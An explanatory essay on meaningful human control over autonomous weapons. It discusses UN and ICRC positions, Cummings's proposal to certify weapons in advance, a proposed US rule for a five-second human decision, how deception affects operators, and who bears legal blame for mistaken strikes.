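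States also disagree about the meaning of the words they kept. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said just before the adoption that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control of a weapon. Russia's delegate said at the United Nations meeting a week later that each state should decide what form human control takes. Earlier in the talks, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States objected that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term that states understood differently. It wanted the group to spell out existing legal duties and specific measures to meet them.

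Neither the directive nor the UN drafts explicitly require evidence of how operators perform under deception. The directive comes closer because it requires tests against an enemy who adapts.

### Human control as a minimum

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, bases its case for human control on ethics and law, not on how accurate people are. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told KPBS that letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions crosses a "moral red line", a problem that better technology cannot fix. She also argued that commanders are legally responsible for the lawful use of force and that a machine cannot be held legally accountable.

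If this is right, a high miss rate does not refute the case for human control, just as wrongful convictions do not show that courts should do without judges. But it raises the question of what counts as control. An operator who approves an attack on a decoy because every available display shows a missile has made a decision, but has exercised little judgment. A state could formally satisfy the moral principle by having such an operator approve attacks.

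The ICRC's proposals partly answer this, because many of them apply before anyone has to judge a track. *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. A tank is likely to still be a military object when a weapon finds it, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may by then carry only civilians.

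Such limits can reduce harm even when the operator has been fooled. At the 14% rate in the example, a weapon that may fire 50 times without renewed permission would fire seven wrongful shots on average, and one limited to five would fire 0.7. But an attacker could send six cheap decoys and leave the defence waiting for permission. Limits on what a weapon may attack do little when a target is misidentified. A rule allowing attacks only on military aircraft would not have saved Flight 655, because the Vincennes crew believed they were firing at an F-14.

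### Certifying the weapon instead

Cummings, who worked on the Tomahawk and Duke experiments and once flew fighters for the US Navy, thinks people in the debate expect too much of the operator. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she points out that "meaningful human control" could mean launching a weapon from 4,000 miles away or watching it until impact with the power to abort. Both can leave the operator with poor information and little time, and she doubts that either is meaningful.

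One of her examples is the shoot-down of two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. American F-15 pilots, who had full control of their weapons throughout, misidentified the helicopters as Iraqi and killed all 26 people aboard. A controller on an AWACS radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the controller talking to the fighters did not know this. One investigation counted 130 contributing human errors.

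Cummings would have senior decision-makers certify in advance that a target is legitimate and specify the conditions under which forces may attack it. Engineers and the armed forces would certify, also beforehand, that the weapon can find that target and respond to changing events significantly better than a human in similar circumstances. In 2019 she thought that the Tomahawk met this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets, but that weapons relying on machine learning to recognise moving targets did not, because image-recognition software could mislabel a school bus lying on its side. Machine vision has improved greatly since then, so her judgement of the machine-learning weapons may be out of date, but her proposed standard does not depend on that judgement.

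Certification has an advantage over relying on an operator at the last moment because testers can take weeks to look for errors that a crew would have only seconds to notice. It also makes someone other than the operator responsible for design faults.

But a certificate covers only the conditions the testers tried. To show with 95% confidence that a weapon's error rate is below 1%, they would have to run about 300 independent trials without an error. Showing that it is below 0.2% would take about 1,500 such trials. Even then, the result may not hold for a decoy that an enemy invents a year later. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots argues that realistic simulations could not reliably test more complex systems. Certifying the weapon would not have prevented the Belgrade embassy bombing either, because, as Cummings accepts, the mistake was in the choice of target.

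Her standard also depends on evidence about people, because showing that a weapon outperforms humans under deception requires measuring how humans perform under the same deception. Certification and human control therefore need much of the same research. Current rules do not explicitly require measuring human performance under deception.

### A human role in US law

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to guarantee a human role by law. In an April 2026 paper, it proposes giving a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to time-critical defensive systems. The group also wants Congress to require AI systems to meet standards for robustness, human oversight and explainability before the Pentagon awards a contract, and to require a standard document listing their known failures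 and appropriate uses.

The best argument for a statute is that the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive but needs Congress to change a law. The unannounced change to targeting doctrine gives some support to this concern. There is also a reason to legislate early, because once the armed forces have bought a weapon and planned operations around it, adding time for a human decision may mean redesigning it. A minimum time for that decision is also easier to check than whether someone used "appropriate" judgment.

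Five seconds is very little time to discover a deception, since the quickest check in Manzey and colleagues' experiments took about eight. An operator with no independent source of information would learn nothing more even in a minute. The group recognises that supervision can turn into rubber-stamping, and a short wait might at least prevent the most careless approvals.

The exception for defensive systems is hard to avoid. A missile flying at twice the speed of sound covers about 3.4 kilometres in five seconds, and a gun protecting a ship may have to fire in less time than that. But the exception could also cover Patriot and Aegis when they face missiles. In both of the 2003 mistakes, the Patriot crews thought they were shooting at missiles, so the rule might not have applied to either.

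If a weapon must wait for a human, an enemy can also disable it by jamming the link between them. Commanders could waive the rule whenever they expect jamming, but that would let an enemy use jamming to remove human oversight. The paper acknowledges that autonomy is most useful where communications fail, and that the risk of mistaken attacks is highest there because nobody can recall the weapon.

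### Could machines make fewer mistakes?

Software does not get tired, frightened or bored, and it can apply the same test to the thousandth track as to the first. On the Vincennes, the Aegis system correctly recorded the airliner's altitude while frightened crew members reported a descent that never happened. Russia's delegate argued in September that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm that war does. Cummings thinks that if weapons prove better than people at identifying targets, armed forces would have an obligation to use them.

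This is a good reason not to let a tired crew overrule accurate software at will, but a weaker reason to remove the crew. Even if people working alone would make more mistakes than the machine, the relevant comparison is between the machine alone and the machine with someone who can veto its shots. In the example, the operator under deception misses most of the machine's errors but still prevents 60 wrongful engagements, while also blocking 120 correct ones. The machine alone would be better only if the 60 wrongful engagements did less harm than blocking the 120 correct ones, as might be the case in a missile attack on a city.

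Machines also tend to fail together. If 20 batteries run the same software and respond identically, a deception with a 20% chance of fooling the software will fool four batteries on average, but in any one case it will fool all 20 or none. Twenty crews with the same chance of being fooled, each judging independently, would almost never all be fooled. Real crews share training, orders and data links, so they are not fully independent, but some may have evidence that others lack, as on the night of the Gettysburg shoot-down.

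The balance also depends on the type of software. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that engineers can in principle trace why older systems such as Patriot and Aegis produced a given answer, because people wrote their rules. A machine-learning system may give a confident wrong answer when conditions differ from its training data, with no sign that anything has changed. That makes it harder for an operator to catch the error and for anyone to know in advance whether the machine will do better alone.

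### Can an operator who was set up to fail be blamed?

The UN draft holds states and individuals responsible for their decisions about autonomous weapons, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. This rule does not determine which person is at fault.

To convict someone of a war crime, prosecutors must usually prove a guilty state of mind. In 2023, the legal scholar Antonio Coco examined how automation bias and complacency affect individual responsibility for such crimes. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, most crimes require intent and knowledge, and a person who lacked them because of a mistake of fact is not criminally responsible. An operator who honestly believes that an airliner is an attacking fighter does not intend to attack civilians. A conviction is therefore harder to obtain the more fully the operator believed the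 machine's mistaken identification.

An operator who suspects that the label is wrong and fires anyway may be reckless rather than honestly mistaken. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, though it is doubtful whether the Rome Statute generally goes that far. A rule that punished recklessness but excused honest belief could give operators a reason not to check the label closely. Courts can reduce that problem by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

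The Rome Statute can hold commanders responsible for crimes by their forces that they should have known about, but a commander can't be convicted on this basis if the operator's honest mistake was not a crime. The state can still owe compensation, because its responsibility does not depend on convicting anyone.

Armed forces normally treat shooting down a friendly aircraft as a disciplinary matter, and carelessness can be enough to justify punishment. When operators are being deceived, however, a missed error is much weaker evidence of carelessness than it is in ordinary conditions. Suppose that one operator in 20 is careless and misses every error. If operators as a whole miss 10% of errors, the careless ones account for half of the misses. If deception raises the overall figure to 70%, they account for only about 7%. An armed force that punished every operator who missed an error in those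 conditions would be punishing mostly careful people.

Some operators would still deserve blame, such as one who ignored a reliable camera while there was time to look. A fair inquiry would ask what a competent operator with the same training, information and time would have done. It would ask the same about whoever chose the firing mode, sent out an unprepared crew or accepted a known fault. The Gettysburg investigators did part of this when they looked beyond the captain to earlier decisions. Cummings would also include manufacturers. The United States protects them from liability for battlefield accidents, and Cummings wants that protection to end for autonomous weapons.

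How an armed force assigns blame also affects what it learns. Operators who expect to be punished for being deceived have a reason not to report near misses, which are often the only warning that a deception works.
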